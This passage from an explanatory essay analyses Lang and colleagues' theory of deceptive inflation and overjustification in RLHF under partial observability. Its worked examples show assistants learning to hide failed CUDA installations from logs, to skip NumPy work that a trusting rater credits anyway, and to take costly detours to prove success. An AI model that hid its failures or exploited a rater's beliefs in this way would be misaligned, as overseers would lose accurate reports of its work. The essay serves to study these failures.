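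Raising the rater's suspicion from 0.5 to 0.9 has therefore removed the deception without producing the right behaviour. No other level of suspicion would produce it either, because

J_obs(hide) − J_obs(stop) = p(10 + p_H(5 + r)),

which is positive whenever the installation has any chance of success. An assistant that hides its errors produces either the same log as stopping or a log with a visible success, so it can only look better. Suspicion widens the gap, because it counts against an assistant that stops every time and against one that hides errors only when the installation fails.

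Filan suggested that people accept overjustification because they worry about deception, and Emmons agreed that it could be seen as a tax on caution. In this example, when p = 0.1, a cautious rater ends up 3.5 points below the best policy and a trusting rater 4.4 points below it, so caution is still the better choice. This holds for any p, because suspicion here only makes the assistant report its failures instead of hiding them. Suspicion might do more harm in a task where a trusting rater would have got the best policy.

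Filan also pointed out that the rater's belief helps to create the behaviour it is about. If he thought an AI had an 80% chance of being deceptive, it would overjustify, and if he thought the chance was 1%, it would deceive him. (With r = 1, a suspicion of 80% would fall just short of the threshold, but it would be enough if r were above 1.25.) To be right, a rater needs a belief that matches the AI it produces. When the assistant in the example hides its errors, every log that doesn't mention CUDA hides a failure, so a suspicion of 0.5 is too low. If the rater learned this and raised p_H to 1, retraining would produce an assistant that reports its failures. The rater would then see no more logs that don't mention CUDA, and so no evidence against their suspicion, even if the assistant ought to be stopping.

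Emmons replied that he and his colleagues had considered letting a person choose the belief for its effect on training, which they called "strategically choosing B". When p = 0.5 and r = 1, a rater could get the best policy by judging silent logs as if p_H were 0.9, whatever they really thought. When p = 0.1, no choice of p_H would produce that policy.

### The simulation

Lang and colleagues also tested these predictions in a simulation. Instead of a human rater, they used a formula for the exact probability that a Boltzmann-rational rater with suspicion p_H would prefer one trajectory to another. The data covered all 28 possible pairs of the eight trajectories. A naive learner, which assumed that the rater had seen everything, then estimated a reward for each state by logistic regression, a standard way of fitting probabilities to choices between two options. This took 113,400 small updates.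 Finally, they used value iteration, an algorithm that finds the best policy in a small and fully known environment, to determine how an assistant would maximise the learned rewards.

With r = 1, p = 0.5 and p_H = 0.5, the resulting policy hid errors in all ten training runs. With p = 0.1 and p_H = 0.9, it attempted the installation with normal logging in all ten. A learner that took the rater's belief into account chose to stop in the second setting, but still hid errors in the first. When p was fixed at 0.5 and r and p_H were varied, the behaviour switched exactly where the formula 5/(5 + r) predicted. In the paper's other example, about an assistant that gives up some reward to prove its success, a few cases did not fit the prediction.

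Unlike the learner in the theory, the simulated one had to compute every return as a sum of rewards for single states. This restriction could have made the prediction fail, but in this example the rater's estimates happen to be sums of this kind. If r = 1, p_H = 0.5, and the final state, in which the assistant has stopped, has zero reward, then the following rewards reproduce the rater's choices exactly.

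| State | True reward | Reward that fits the rater's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers installed | 1 | 1 |
| CUDA installed | 10 | 13 |
| Reported failure | −5 | −2 |
| Hidden failure | −6 | 0 |

The learner gives a hidden failure the same reward as having stopped, because the rater cannot tell them apart. Reported failures and successes both gain 3 points, because the rater's suspicion lowers the value of every log that doesn't mention CUDA by that amount. The learned rewards fit the rater's choices exactly only because Lang and colleagues assume that the rater is equally suspicious of an empty log and one that shows only the drivers. If the rater were more suspicious of one than the other, no set of state rewards would fit all the rater's choices.

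The agreement confirms that the algebra is right and that an ordinary fitting procedure can reach the predicted policy. It isn't evidence that people judge silent logs this way, because the researchers built the simulated rater from the same formula they used to derive the threshold. They also gave the learner exact probabilities instead of a limited number of noisy choices. Since value iteration evaluates every action, the simulation doesn't show that an assistant learning by trial and error would discover the suffix.

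Training real language models produces less exact thresholds. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used a program that rewarded a model either for an unchecked claim, such as that some code is correct, or for a counterexample that the program could confirm. They predicted that honesty would survive if counterexamples brought more reward on average than unchecked claims, given how often the model's attempts succeeded before training. No run above this threshold ended with the model bluffing almost every time, but some runs slightly below it stayed honest because the model got better at finding valid evidence as it trained. In the CUDA example, by contrast, the assistant's chance of success never changes.

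## Second example: an agent pays to prove its success

In the CUDA example, the assistant could keep a failed installation from showing in the log. In Lang and colleagues' second example, successful work leaves no trace in the log by default. The assistant can earn more approval by giving up some true reward to make its work visible or, if the rater is trusting enough, by not doing the work.

### The task and the log

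The user wants Python and would also like its NumPy library. Installing Python always works and produces a success message. Installing NumPy works with probability p. By default, the NumPy command prints a message only if something goes wrong. With the `--verbose` option, it also prints details of a successful installation, which the user would rather not read. The option doesn't change the chance of success.

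The table gives the returns relative to a computer with only Python installed. Here, r is the penalty for clutter, not the penalty for concealment as before.

| After installing Python, the assistant | True return G | Log entry about NumPy |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 0 | None |
| installs NumPy with default settings | 5 | None |
| installs NumPy with the verbose option | 5 − r | Details of the installation |
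| fails to install NumPy, with either setting | −1 | Error message |

A log that doesn't mention NumPy could mean that the assistant stopped or that it succeeded quietly. Lang and colleagues write p_D for the rater's optimism, which is the probability the rater gives to a quiet success after seeing this log. The rater therefore values the log at 5p_D points.

### Why the best policy never wins

An attempt with default settings is worth 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1 points on average, so it is the best policy whenever p is above 1/6. But it never looks best to the rater. Stopping always produces the silent log, while a default attempt produces the silent log when it works and an error when it doesn't. The difference in apparent value is

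J_obs(stop) − J_obs(default) = (1 − p)(1 + 5p_D),

which is positive whenever the installation can fail. No level of optimism changes this, so "strategically choosing B" cannot rescue the best policy here.

Judging the default policy accurately would not preserve it either. If the assistant always attempted the installation with default settings, every silent log would mean success, and a rater who knew this would set p_D to 1 and judge the policy perfectly. Training against those judgments would still teach the assistant to stop, because stopping would earn the full 5 points every time without the risk of an error.

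This leaves the verbose option as the only competitor to stopping. It hides nothing, so its apparent value equals its true value, p(5 − r) − (1 − p) = p(6 − r) − 1. It beats stopping when this exceeds 5p_D, that is, when

p_D < q, where q = (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5.

For p = 0.5 and r = 1, q is 0.3. A rater who thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of meaning success is therefore too trusting, even though half of all attempts succeed. Unlike the threshold in the CUDA example, q depends on the assistant's skill. If p rises to 0.9, q rises to 0.7, because an assistant that seldom fails has more successes to show. A high enough r makes proof pointless. At p = 0.5, q falls to zero when r reaches 4, and above that the assistant skips the installation whatever the rater believes.

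### A doubtful rater and a trusting one

The next table gives the three policies at p = 0.5 and r = 1 for two raters, one who doubts that silence means success and one who assumes it.

| Policy after installing Python | J | J_obs at p_D = 0.1 | J_obs at p_D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install NumPy with default settings | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy with the verbose option | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

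With the doubtful rater, naive RLHF selects the verbose option. This rater undervalues each quiet success by 4.5 points, and half of all default attempts end in one, so E− is 2.25 under the best policy. The verbose option lowers E− to 0 but also lowers J from 2 to 1.5, so choosing it is overjustification. It is not deceptive inflation, because E+ is zero under both policies. In a single comparison with β = 1, the rater prefers a verbose success to a silent log 97% of the time. If they knew that the silent log was also a success, they would prefer it 73% of the time.

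With the trusting rater, naive RLHF selects stopping. The assistant never installs NumPy, but the rater still credits it with 4.5 points. E+ rises from 0 to 4.5 and J_obs from 1.75 to 4.5, so this is deceptive inflation. The log contains nothing false. The assistant has learned only that this rater takes a silent log as a sign of success and scores it half a point higher than a proven success.

Lang and colleagues also ran their simulation on this example, and all ten training runs behaved as predicted at both levels of optimism. When they varied r and p_D with p fixed at 0.5, four cases departed from the predicted threshold. One possible cause is that their learner gives each state a single reward, which fitted the rater's estimates exactly in the CUDA example but cannot do so here. If the assistant tries NumPy without Python and fails, the rater's estimate is 1 point lower than if it had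 done nothing. If it fails after installing Python, the estimate is 1 + 5p_D points lower than if it had stopped, because the rater gives credit for the possibility that NumPy is installed when the assistant stops. Both failures lead to the same state in the model, so no single reward can match both gaps. In a blog post about the paper, lead author Leon Lang writes that he expects such mismatches to leave the basic picture unchanged.

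### A skipped installation that counts as overjustification

The text of the example describes skipping the installation as deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues' table of results also marks it as overjustification, which is correct under their definition. The trusting rater gives a quiet success only 90% of its worth, so E− is 0.25 under the default policy. When the assistant skips the installation, E− falls to 0 and J falls from 2 to 0. As with the dirt under the couch, the assistant has not justified anything, and E− falls only because there are no successes left to undervalue.

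The definition can't distinguish this from real proof because the rater's belief stays fixed during training. Each trajectory therefore has a fixed underestimation error, and a policy can lower the average, E−, only by making undervalued trajectories rarer. E− falls whether the policy replaces them with trajectories where the same work is visible, as the verbose option does, or with trajectories where the agent didn't do the work.

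The sizes of the two changes sometimes show whether deceptive inflation or overjustification is the better description. For the trusting rater, E+ rises by 4.5 and E− falls by only 0.25, so skipping looks overwhelmingly like deceptive inflation. But if the rater is doubtful, with p_D = 0.1, and the clutter is annoying enough that r = 4.5, verbose logging is no longer worthwhile and the assistant skips the installation. E+ then rises by 0.5 while E− falls by 2.25, so by size this is mostly overjustification, even though the assistant has shown the rater nothing.

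At p_D = 0 the mismatch is complete. (Lang and colleagues keep p_D strictly between 0 and 1 in this example, but their definitions allow any belief.) With r still at 4.5, the assistant again stops after Python, and the rater correctly concludes that it did not install NumPy. E+ is zero, while E− falls from 2.5 to 0 and J from 2 to 0, so the behaviour is pure overjustification. The assistant has given up work for which it would have received no credit. This is a real way for training to go wrong, and the theorem correctly identifies it, but it has little in common with the example of carrying a broom through the living room.

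Adding a requirement that E+ does not rise would remove the trusting rater's case from the definition and keep the last case, but it would also exclude some behaviour that should count as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. Suppose one assistant has to install both CUDA and NumPy, and the rater judges the two parts of the log separately. With p = 0.5 and r = 1 for each task, and with p_H = 0.5 and p_D = 0.1, the assistant learns to hide its CUDA failures and to print the details of its NumPy successes. Hiding the failures raises E+ from 0 to 1.5, and printing the details lowers E− from 2.25 to 0. Here a different act meets each definition, whereas the skipped installation is a single act that meets both.

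A better test would be whether the task still gets done as often as under the reference policy. NumPy gets installed half the time with the verbose option and never when the assistant stops. Applying this test in general would require splitting the return into the value of the task and the penalty for the display, which the published definition avoids by using only the total return.

### Whether overjustification is a failure

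Filan doubted that the result was bad even when the assistant does prove its success. He granted that it is bad by definition, since the AI does worse than it could. But someone who worries that an AI is doing things wrong, and who has to design the next one, might want the AI to put effort into showing what is happening.

Emmons described overjustification to Filan as "a trade-off in two things that we want", doing the task and knowing how it went, rather than as a new danger. Everyone would choose to be informed if it had no downside. He also called overjustification the counterpart of deception, a "force for good" inside the same training process. In his blog post, Lang likewise treats a drop in E− as harmless or even positive in itself, and as a failure only when achieving it lowers J. His example is a child who vacuums whichever rooms the parents are in. The parents learn more about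 the cleaning, but the house gets no cleaner and they have to put up with the noise.

Much of this disagreement depends on what J includes, since it is supposed to cover everything the rater cares about. If the details of the installation would help a designer by 2 points and the clutter takes away 1, then the verbose option is worth a point more than a quiet success, and choosing it is the best policy. On this view, Filan's designer is pointing out that the returns omit the value of information, not asking for overjustification. The omission is hard to fix because the benefit of a verbose log depends on what its reader already knows, while the rewards here depend only on the state of the computer. The benefit may also go to a different person, since the user puts up with the clutter and the designer learns from the log.

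Emmons gave another reason why some of the effort spent on proving success may be unavoidable. At the start of training, an AI may not know what people want. If it works where they can't see, it may have to spend effort showing them the results before they can give it useful feedback. Filan noted that this point is about how learning proceeds, whereas his own description of overjustification, as what we lose by worrying about deception, was about where training ends up. The definitions and the theorem cover only where training ends up, because they compare finished policies. If showing results early in training made it unnecessary to show them later, the early effort would not count against the final policy.

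The NumPy example supports the relaxed view. The doubtful rater loses half a point to clutter, while the trusting rater loses 2 points and is also wrong about what is on the computer. Whatever values are chosen, RLHF selects the verbose option only when its true value exceeds 5p_D, which is never negative, so in this example an assistant that proves its work always does at least as well as one that skips it. The CUDA example is less reassuring. To prove that it had not hidden a failure, the assistant attempted an installation that would probably go wrong, and the user lost 3.5 points.

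The beneficial incentive also weakens as trust grows. In the NumPy example with r = 1, a proven success looks worse to the evaluator than silence once p_D exceeds 0.8.

### Who pays for the proof

Emmons told Filan that he and his colleagues had not had costly signalling in mind, and that two fields had probably converged on the same phenomenon. He saw one difference, which is that the proof leaves the human worse off, not the AI. In the NumPy example, an assistant that chooses the verbose option for the doubtful rater raises its own score by 1.75 points over the default policy, while the user loses half a point. The algorithm maximises only the rater's estimate, and by that measure the assistant gives up nothing, though Emmons allowed that one could also count the user's loss as the assistant's, since its designers wanted it to serve the user.

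The penalty r also plays a different role from the cost in standard economic models, where a signal is convincing because it would cost too much for somebody who lacked the quality. The verbose log is convincing because a failed installation can't produce it, so it would be just as convincing if r were 0. A developer could therefore reduce r without weakening the evidence, perhaps by folding the details under a one-line summary. If r fell from 1 to 0, the verbose option would be as good for the user as the default one, and choosing it would no longer be overjustification. The threshold q would rise from 0.3 to 0.4, so the assistant would also attempt the installation for some raters whose trust now leads it to skip it.

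An AI can't always prove its success without risking or causing harm. Emmons imagined a robot that washes the dishes in a room without a camera and then carries out a clean porcelain plate as proof, at the risk of dropping it. The AI may also prove something it deserves no credit for. In a mathematical example by Lang and colleagues, chance decides whether an episode starts in a good state or in another that looks the same. A policy that starts in the good state can go straight to the end, which leaves the rater unsure where it began, or take a harmful detour that is possible only from the good state. If the good state is valuable enough, naive RLHF selects the detour, which makes the rater worse off but proves that the policy had a good start.

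## Where the definitions give doubtful verdicts

Both definitions compare a policy with a reference policy, and the errors they measure depend on the rater's beliefs. So far the reference has been the truly best policy, and the raters have held plausible beliefs about what a log or a bare floor means. With a different reference or a rater whose beliefs are less plausible, harmless behaviour can count as deceptive inflation, and harmful behaviour can meet neither definition.

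### The phone book and the stain

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons told Filan that he and his colleagues tested versions of their definition on small thought experiments, asking whether a person would call each behaviour deception. In one, a robot stands still instead of reading the phone book aloud. Lang and colleagues do not classify this as deception because they count only errors about the return.

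But people can also be wrong about things that matter to them. Suppose the flat has a stain behind the bookcase that no robot can remove. The stain lowers the value of the evening by 2 points, but the owner doesn't suspect it is there. If a robot cleans both rooms and leaves the bookcase alone, the evening is worth 3 − 2 = 1 but looks worth 3 to the owner. Another robot pulls out the bookcase to show the stain, which leaves it time to clean only one room. The evening is then worth 2 − 2 = 0, and the owner knows it. Relative to the robot that shows the stain, the robot that cleans both rooms raises E+ from 0 to 2 and J_obs from 0 to 3. The definition therefore classifies its behavior as deceptive inflation, although it did its job and hid nothing.

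Using the truly best policy as the reference removes this verdict. That policy also cleans both rooms and leaves the bookcase alone, so the owner is equally wrong about the stain under either policy and E+ does not rise.

An agent that does nothing can still count as deceptive under the definition. For example, the assistant that skipped NumPy for the trusting rater caused the rater to misjudge the return, an error that good work would have avoided.

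### When the best policy is also informative

Filan raised a harder case, in which the best possible policy might tell people many things as a by-product of doing the task extremely well. An ordinary trained AI that tells them less would then count as deceptive, even if nobody could have trained it to match that policy.

A change to the bookcase example shows how this happens. Suppose removing dust from behind the bookcase is worth 1 extra point. The best robot moves the bookcase, cleans behind it, and also cleans both rooms. The owner sees the stain and correctly values the evening at 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. A weaker robot cleans both rooms but can't move the bookcase, so its evening is worth 1 but looks worth 3 to the owner. Its E+ is 2, compared with 0 for the best robot, and its J_obs is 3, compared with 2, so it shows deceptive inflation relative to the best robot.

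That label would be reasonable for a robot that was strong enough to move the bookcase but learned not to because its ratings fell whenever the stain came into view, but much less reasonable for a robot that was never strong enough. The definition treats both robots alike because it compares only what the policies do and how the rater judges the results, without accounting for what the robot could have learned.

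Emmons replied that he and his colleagues had considered a template that would let people choose any reference policy. Someone who thought the best policy taught unrealistically well could choose a reference that helps people but hasn't learned to teach so well. In the example, this might be the best policy for a robot that can't move the bookcase. The weaker robot already follows that policy, so it would show neither failure.

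Emmons and his coauthors decided against promoting the definitions as a template for use with other reference policies (π_ref), because changing the reference policy can greatly change what a definition means. Emmons thought people might accidentally choose the wrong policy, though he also thought some alternatives could be sensible. The published definitions nevertheless allow any π_ref.

Whether a policy shows deceptive inflation can depend on the reference policy. In the CUDA example with p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 and r = 1, the assistant that hides its errors shows deceptive inflation relative to one that logs normally. But it shows neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification relative to an assistant that tries to install CUDA without the drivers, always fails, and hides the failure. That reference has an E+ of 3, compared with 1.5 for the assistant under test.

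### A counterexample to the theorem with other references

Filan asked whether the theorem would still hold if the reference could be any policy. Emmons believed it would not. Filan suggested that listeners look for a small counterexample, and the CUDA example already contains one.

When p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9 and r = 1, the best policy is to install the drivers and stop, but naive RLHF selects an attempt to install CUDA with normal logging. The selected policy's J and J_obs are both −2.5, and both its errors are zero. The table compares it with the other five policies.

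| Reference policy | J | J_obs | E+ | E− | What the selected policy shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 | Overjustification |
| Do nothing | 0 | −5.4 | 0 | 5.4 | Overjustification |
| Install the drivers, try CUDA and hide any error | −3.4 | −2.86 | 0.54 | 0 | Neither |
| Try CUDA without the drivers, with normal logging | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
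| Try CUDA without the drivers and hide the error | −6 | −5.4 | 0.6 | 0 | Neither |

The clearest counterexample takes the open attempt without the drivers as the reference policy. The rater sees that this attempt failed and judges it correctly, so its overestimation and underestimation errors are both zero, as they are for the selected policy. Since neither error changes between the two policies, neither definition applies, even though the selected policy is 3.5 points worse than the best one.

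Lang and colleagues explain in their blog post that moving away from a truly best policy can't raise J, so a rise in J_obs must widen the gap between apparent and true value. But training that starts from a bad policy can raise both J and J_obs. In the counterexample, both rise from −5 to −2.5, and the gap stays at zero.

Emmons told Filan that a suboptimal reference would break the link between what RLHF selects and the true reward. But the lemma behind the theorem requires only that the reference be truly better than the selected policy and look worse. Doing nothing is not the best policy here, but it meets both conditions, and the selected policy shows overjustification relative to it. A developer who doesn't know the best policy could therefore still use the lemma with any policy known to be better than the trained one.

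A policy can show deceptive inflation even when the reference policy is truly worse. Such a reference rules out only overjustification, which requires J to fall. With p = 0.5 and p_H = 0.5, the assistant that hides its errors shows deceptive inflation relative to one that stops after installing the drivers, because it raises E+ from 0 to 1.5 and J_obs from −2 to 4.5. J also rises, from 1 to 3, so the user is better off despite being deceived more often.

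Using a truly best policy as the reference doesn't always settle which labels apply, because there may be more than one such policy. In the NumPy example, suppose the user doesn't mind clutter, so r = 0. With p = 0.5, the default settings and the verbose option both have a J of 2, and no policy does better. The trusting rater, with p_D = 0.9, still rewards the assistant for skipping the installation. Skipping is deceptive inflation relative to either policy. It is also overjustification relative to the default settings, because E− falls from 0.25 to 0, but not relative to the verbose option, where E− is already 0.

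### The refrigerator door

The definitions use the rater's actual beliefs, however strange. Filan pointed out that the same robot could therefore count as deceptive or not, depending on how bad the rater is at forming true beliefs. Emmons gave an extreme example in which a robot opens the refrigerator door and its badly confused owner concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. The robot could then count as deceptive even though it was only opening the door.

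If the task was to fetch milk, the definition gives a sensible answer. The best policy, which serves as the reference, also opens the door, so the owner is just as confused under it and E+ doesn't rise. The verdict is doubtful if opening the door was unnecessary. The robot then raises both E+ and J_obs relative to a policy that leaves it shut, so its behavior counts as deceptive inflation.

Emmons replied that the definition matches ordinary ideas of deception best when the policy results from optimisation. He did not have in mind a robot that opens refrigerators for no particular reason. But if opening the door makes people approve of the robot more, RLHF will tend to find and reinforce that behaviour. Suppose the owner of the two-room flat values any evening with an open refrigerator at 3 points, while cleaning with the door shut earns only 2.75 on average because the mop sometimes breaks.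 RLHF would then teach the robot to open the door, and once the door was open, cleaning would not raise its score.

This is a good reason to be careful about where to apply the definition, but it adds a condition that the definition doesn't contain. Two robots could behave identically even though an engineer programmed one to open the refrigerator without considering the owner's beliefs, while the other learned to do it from the owner's ratings. Both would meet the definition, because it contains nothing about how a policy came about. Telling them apart would require other evidence, such as whether the behaviour changes after retraining with a less confused owner.

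The theorem is less prone to doubtful verdicts than the definition alone, because it covers only policies that maximise J_obs. An incompletely trained policy can meet the definition in a more accidental way. Suppose an assistant uses the verbose option to show a doubtful rater that NumPy works, but also clumsily corrupts two files every time. Each corrupted file lowers the user's return by 1 point, and only one of them appears in the log. With p = 0.5, p_D = 0.1 and r = 1, the assistant's J_obs is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and its E+ is 1, compared with −0.25 and 0 for the default settings. It therefore shows deceptive inflation, although the verbose log conceals nothing and corrupting the files made the assistant look worse.

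The policy counts as deceptive inflation because the definition adds up everything a policy does, even though one act raised the overestimation and a different act raised the approval. Full optimisation would remove this case, since corrupting files lowers the assistant's approval by a point and training would discourage it. That supports Emmons's view that the definition suits the end of training better than the middle.

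Filan also mentioned measuring the errors against an ideal observer's beliefs instead of the owner's. An ideal observer would learn nothing about the cleaning from an open refrigerator, so the robot's innocent act would no longer count as deceptive. But the same act would also not count as deceptive if the robot had learned to exploit the owner's confusion, and the definition would give the least protection to the people who are most easily fooled. The theorem would also lose its connection to training, because RLHF maximises how good the behaviour looks to the actual rater, and a policy that looks better to a confused person may not look better to an ideal observer.

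### Where to put zero

Anyone who measures E+ and E− on real data must also fix the zero point of the rater's estimates, because comparisons do not determine it. The overjustification case in the CUDA example shows how much this matters. Lang and colleagues do not make the following calculation, but their example supplies all the numbers. Again let p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9 and r = 1, and add 5.4 points to the rater's estimate of every trajectory.

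| | Rater's estimates | Estimates plus 5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| J_obs of stopping after the drivers | −4.4 | 1 |
| J_obs of trying CUDA with normal logging | −2.5 | 2.9 |
| Change in E+ from stopping to trying | 0 to 0 | 0 to 5.4 |
| Change in E− from stopping to trying | 5.4 to 0 | 0 to 0 |
| What trying shows relative to stopping | Overjustification | Deceptive inflation |

The true returns and the assistant's behaviour are the same in both columns. In both, the silent log looks 0.4 points worse than the reported failure, so with β = 1 the rater still prefers the silent log 40% of the time. All other choice probabilities are also unchanged, so naive RLHF selects the same policy. However, the classification changes from overjustification to deceptive inflation.

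With a smaller constant, both labels apply at once. If the researcher adds 2.7 points, E+ rises from 0 to 2.7 and E− falls from 2.7 to 0. These two changes add up to 5.4 points, and the constant only determines how that total divides between the two failures. The total is fixed because apparent value rises by 1.9 points and true value falls by 3.5, whatever the constant.

A researcher can easily get the constant wrong. In the simulation of the CUDA example with p_H = 0.5, the state rewards that exactly fit the rater's choices produce returns 3 points above the rater's real estimates. A researcher who treated those returns as the rater's beliefs would conclude that the rater overestimates an installation even when the log plainly shows its result. The unit can also be wrong if β is unknown. If the researcher makes every estimate twice as large as it should be, trying CUDA raises E+ from 0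 to 1.1 and appears to be deceptive inflation as well as overjustification.

The belief model removes this freedom because it defines the estimate as an average of true returns. No trajectory in the example is worth more than 11 points, so no belief could give a visible success an estimated value of 16.4. Lang and colleagues also assume that the rater considers only trajectories that could have produced the log. When the drivers install and the log then shows that CUDA failed, only one trajectory fits. The rater must assign it probability 1 and value it at −4, so the constant has to be zero.

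G and G_obs must share a scale, but the zero point of the true returns doesn't matter. Adding 100 to every true return also adds 100 to every average of true returns, so the errors stay the same. A researcher could try to connect G and G_obs by having the rater compare an evening they watched in full with one they saw only through the cameras. The researcher could then infer from the rater's choices how an estimate differs from a known return. But this works only if the rater has no doubts about the evening they watched in full, which is again an assumption about belief that the researcher can't infer from the choices.

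### Misleading the rater and doing badly

Lang and colleagues also define a measure that needs no reference policy. The misleadingness of a trajectory s is

M(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s).

The estimation error is positive when a trajectory looks better than it is and negative when it looks worse. Example D.7 in the paper's appendix shows that both well-chosen and badly chosen policies can be either misleading or not misleading.

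An agent chooses once among actions a, b, c and d. Each action normally leads to the result of the same name, but one sometimes goes wrong and leads to another result. The rater can't tell result a from result b, or result c from result d, and assigns a 50% probability to each result in a pair. Lang and colleagues specify only the order of the returns and which action can go wrong. The figures in the table are one set that satisfies their conditions.

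| Returns of a, b, c, d | What can go wrong | RLHF selects | True return | Apparent return | M | Loss against the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −20, 4, 2 | d leads to b 10% of the time | c | 4 | 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 10, −20, 4, 12 | d leads to b 10% of the time | c | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 10, 6, 2, 0 | a leads to d 50% of the time | b | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 10, 6, 2, 0 | b leads to d 50% of the time | a | 10 | 8 | −2 | 0 |

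With the returns in the top row, the best action is a, but the rater can't distinguish it from the disastrous b. Both look worth (10 − 20) / 2 = −5 points, while c and d look worth 3. RLHF favors c over d because d occasionally produces the result that looks worth −5. The agent therefore performs badly and looks slightly worse than it is.

If the return of d rises from 2 to 12 and nothing else changes, the agent still selects c, c is still worth 4 points, and the best action is still a. But c looks like it might be d, so its apparent return rises to 8. The agent chooses the same action for the same reason, but the action now looks better than it is instead of worse. Lang and colleagues conclude that naive RLHF does not optimise misleadingness in itself. The algorithm compares apparent returns with each other, but never with the true return.

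The definitions, which compare c with a, do distinguish these two cases from the cases without a loss. When d is worth 2, choosing c is overjustification, because E− falls from 15 to 1 and J from 10 to 4. When d is worth 12, choosing c is both overjustification and deceptive inflation, because E+ also rises from 0 to 4 and J_obs from −5 to 8. In the bottom two rows, the agent chooses the best action, so neither failure occurs relative to that action.

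The verdict on the third row is still uncomfortable, because the agent makes the rater overestimate its result by 2 points every time, yet it doesn't show deceptive inflation. Filan noticed in the interview that the best policy may itself leave people with false beliefs, and that the definition doesn't count an AI as deceptive if it misleads them no more than that policy does. The overestimate doesn't lead anyone to choose a worse policy, since every other action is truly worse. But someone who relies on the rater's estimate to decide whether to use the agent at all would still be wrong by 2 points, and would have to look at M or E+ directly to detect the error.

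## What has to be assumed about the rater

Lang and colleagues assume very little about the rater when they define deceptive inflation and overjustification. They assume more to show that RLHF leads to either failure, but even then the rater's beliefs do not have to be reasonable. The theory applies equally well to a careful observer and to someone who believes that an open refrigerator means the house is clean.

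### What each claim needs

The definitions and the lemma used to prove the theorem need only a true return for each trajectory, the return the rater expects after each sequence of observations, and two policies to compare.

The claim that naive RLHF maximises J_obs requires more assumptions than the definitions do. The rater's choices must be Boltzmann-rational, observations must be deterministic, comparisons must be unlimited, and the learning system must be flexible enough to fit those comparisons. Evidence that people are not Boltzmann-rational therefore weakens this claim but does not affect the definitions.

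### A rater who knows the policy

Scott Emmons told Filan that neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification would occur if the rater's estimate always equalled the true return. A rater with a limited view can't achieve that, but could still be right on average. Lang and colleagues note that the rater is right on average (J_obs = J) if they know exactly which policy the AI follows, how the environment works and what the cameras show, and reason perfectly by Bayes' rule.

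To prove this, let P^π(s) be the probability that policy π produces trajectory s, and let P_O(o | s) be the probability that the rater then sees the observations o. The overall probability of seeing o is

P^π(o) = Σ P^π(s) P_O(o | s), summed over all trajectories s.

By Bayes' rule, the rater's belief after seeing o is

B^π(s | o) = P^π(s) P_O(o | s) / P^π(o).

J_obs is the rater's estimate averaged over everything the policy might show them:

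J_obs(π) = Σ_o P^π(o) Σ_s B^π(s | o) G(s).

Substituting the belief cancels P^π(o) and leaves

J_obs(π) = Σ_s P^π(s) G(s) Σ_o P_O(o | s).

The last sum is 1, because the rater always sees something. What remains is the average true return, J(π).

This rater can still misjudge every trajectory. The owner who thought the flat was 80% likely to be clean each evening, while the robot hid the dirt one evening in five, was right on average but wrong every evening. Even a rater who sees nothing would have J_obs = J if they valued each evening at the policy's average return.

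The dark room also shows why a rater who is right on average may not help training. If two evenings come from the same policy, the rater values them equally and chooses at random, so the rater's answers don't show which evening was better. The rater's knowledge helps only when they compare evenings from different policies and know which policy produced each one.

No real rater has this knowledge. Training keeps changing the policy, so the rater would need a new and exact belief after every change. A rater who knew the policy and its consequences that well could calculate its value without watching it. Naive RLHF also fits one fixed score to each trajectory, whereas this rater's estimate of the same trajectory depends on the policy that produced it. This is why, in the NumPy example, training against accurate judgments of the default policy still taught the assistant to stop.

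### A rater who knows which policies are likely

A more realistic Bayesian rater assigns a prior probability to each policy the AI might have learned. Lang and colleagues give such a rater a simple task in Example D.6 of their appendix. An episode starts in state a or state b, which look the same. From b, the episode always moves to c, which the rater recognises, and stays there. From a, the policy can go straight to c or pass through b first.

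If the policy passes through b, the rater sees two ambiguous states in a row and knows that the episode started in a. If it goes straight to c, the rater sees only one ambiguous state, just as they would after a start in b. (The original example also allows episodes to start in c, but this doesn't affect the choice.)

Lang and colleagues do not specify the numbers. Suppose that both starts are equally likely, state c is worth nothing, and γ = 1. The rater expects a policy to go straight from state a to state c half the time. Half of all episodes start in b, and a quarter start in a and go straight to c. When the rater sees a single ambiguous state, they therefore assign a probability of two thirds to a start in b.

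The table shows what happens from a start in a, first when a is worth −5 and b is worth 1, then when a is worth 5 and b is worth −1.

| Start in a | Path from a | True return | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | Through b | −4 | −4 |
| Bad luck | Straight to c | −5 | −1 |
| Good luck | Through b | 4 | 4 |
| Good luck | Straight to c | 5 | 1 |

The policy cannot control where an episode starts, but it can control whether the rater finds out. In the bad-luck case, the policy should pass through b to collect the extra point, but RLHF trains it to go straight to c, which hides the bad start. Averaged over both starts, E+ rises from 0 to 2 and J falls from −1.5 to −2, so this is deceptive inflation. In the good-luck case, the policy should go straight to c, but RLHF trains it to take the harmful detour mentioned earlier, which loses a point here. E− falls from 2 to 0 and J from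 2 to 1.5, so this is overjustification.

J_obs and J can differ even though this rater also reasons perfectly. In the bad-luck case, going straight to c has a J_obs of −1 and a J of −2, while passing through b has a J_obs of −2.5 and a J of −1.5. The rater overrates the first policy by a point and underrates the second by a point. Averaged over the rater's prior, J_obs and J are both −1.75, so the rater is right on average over the policies they thought possible but wrong about the one they are rating. Training selects the policy with the highest J_obs rather than drawing one at random from the prior, and in this case it selects the one the rater overrates.

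### When the belief helps to create the policy

One remedy is to tell the rater which policy training has produced, train again, and repeat until the rater's belief matches the policy. Filan described this as an equilibrium problem.

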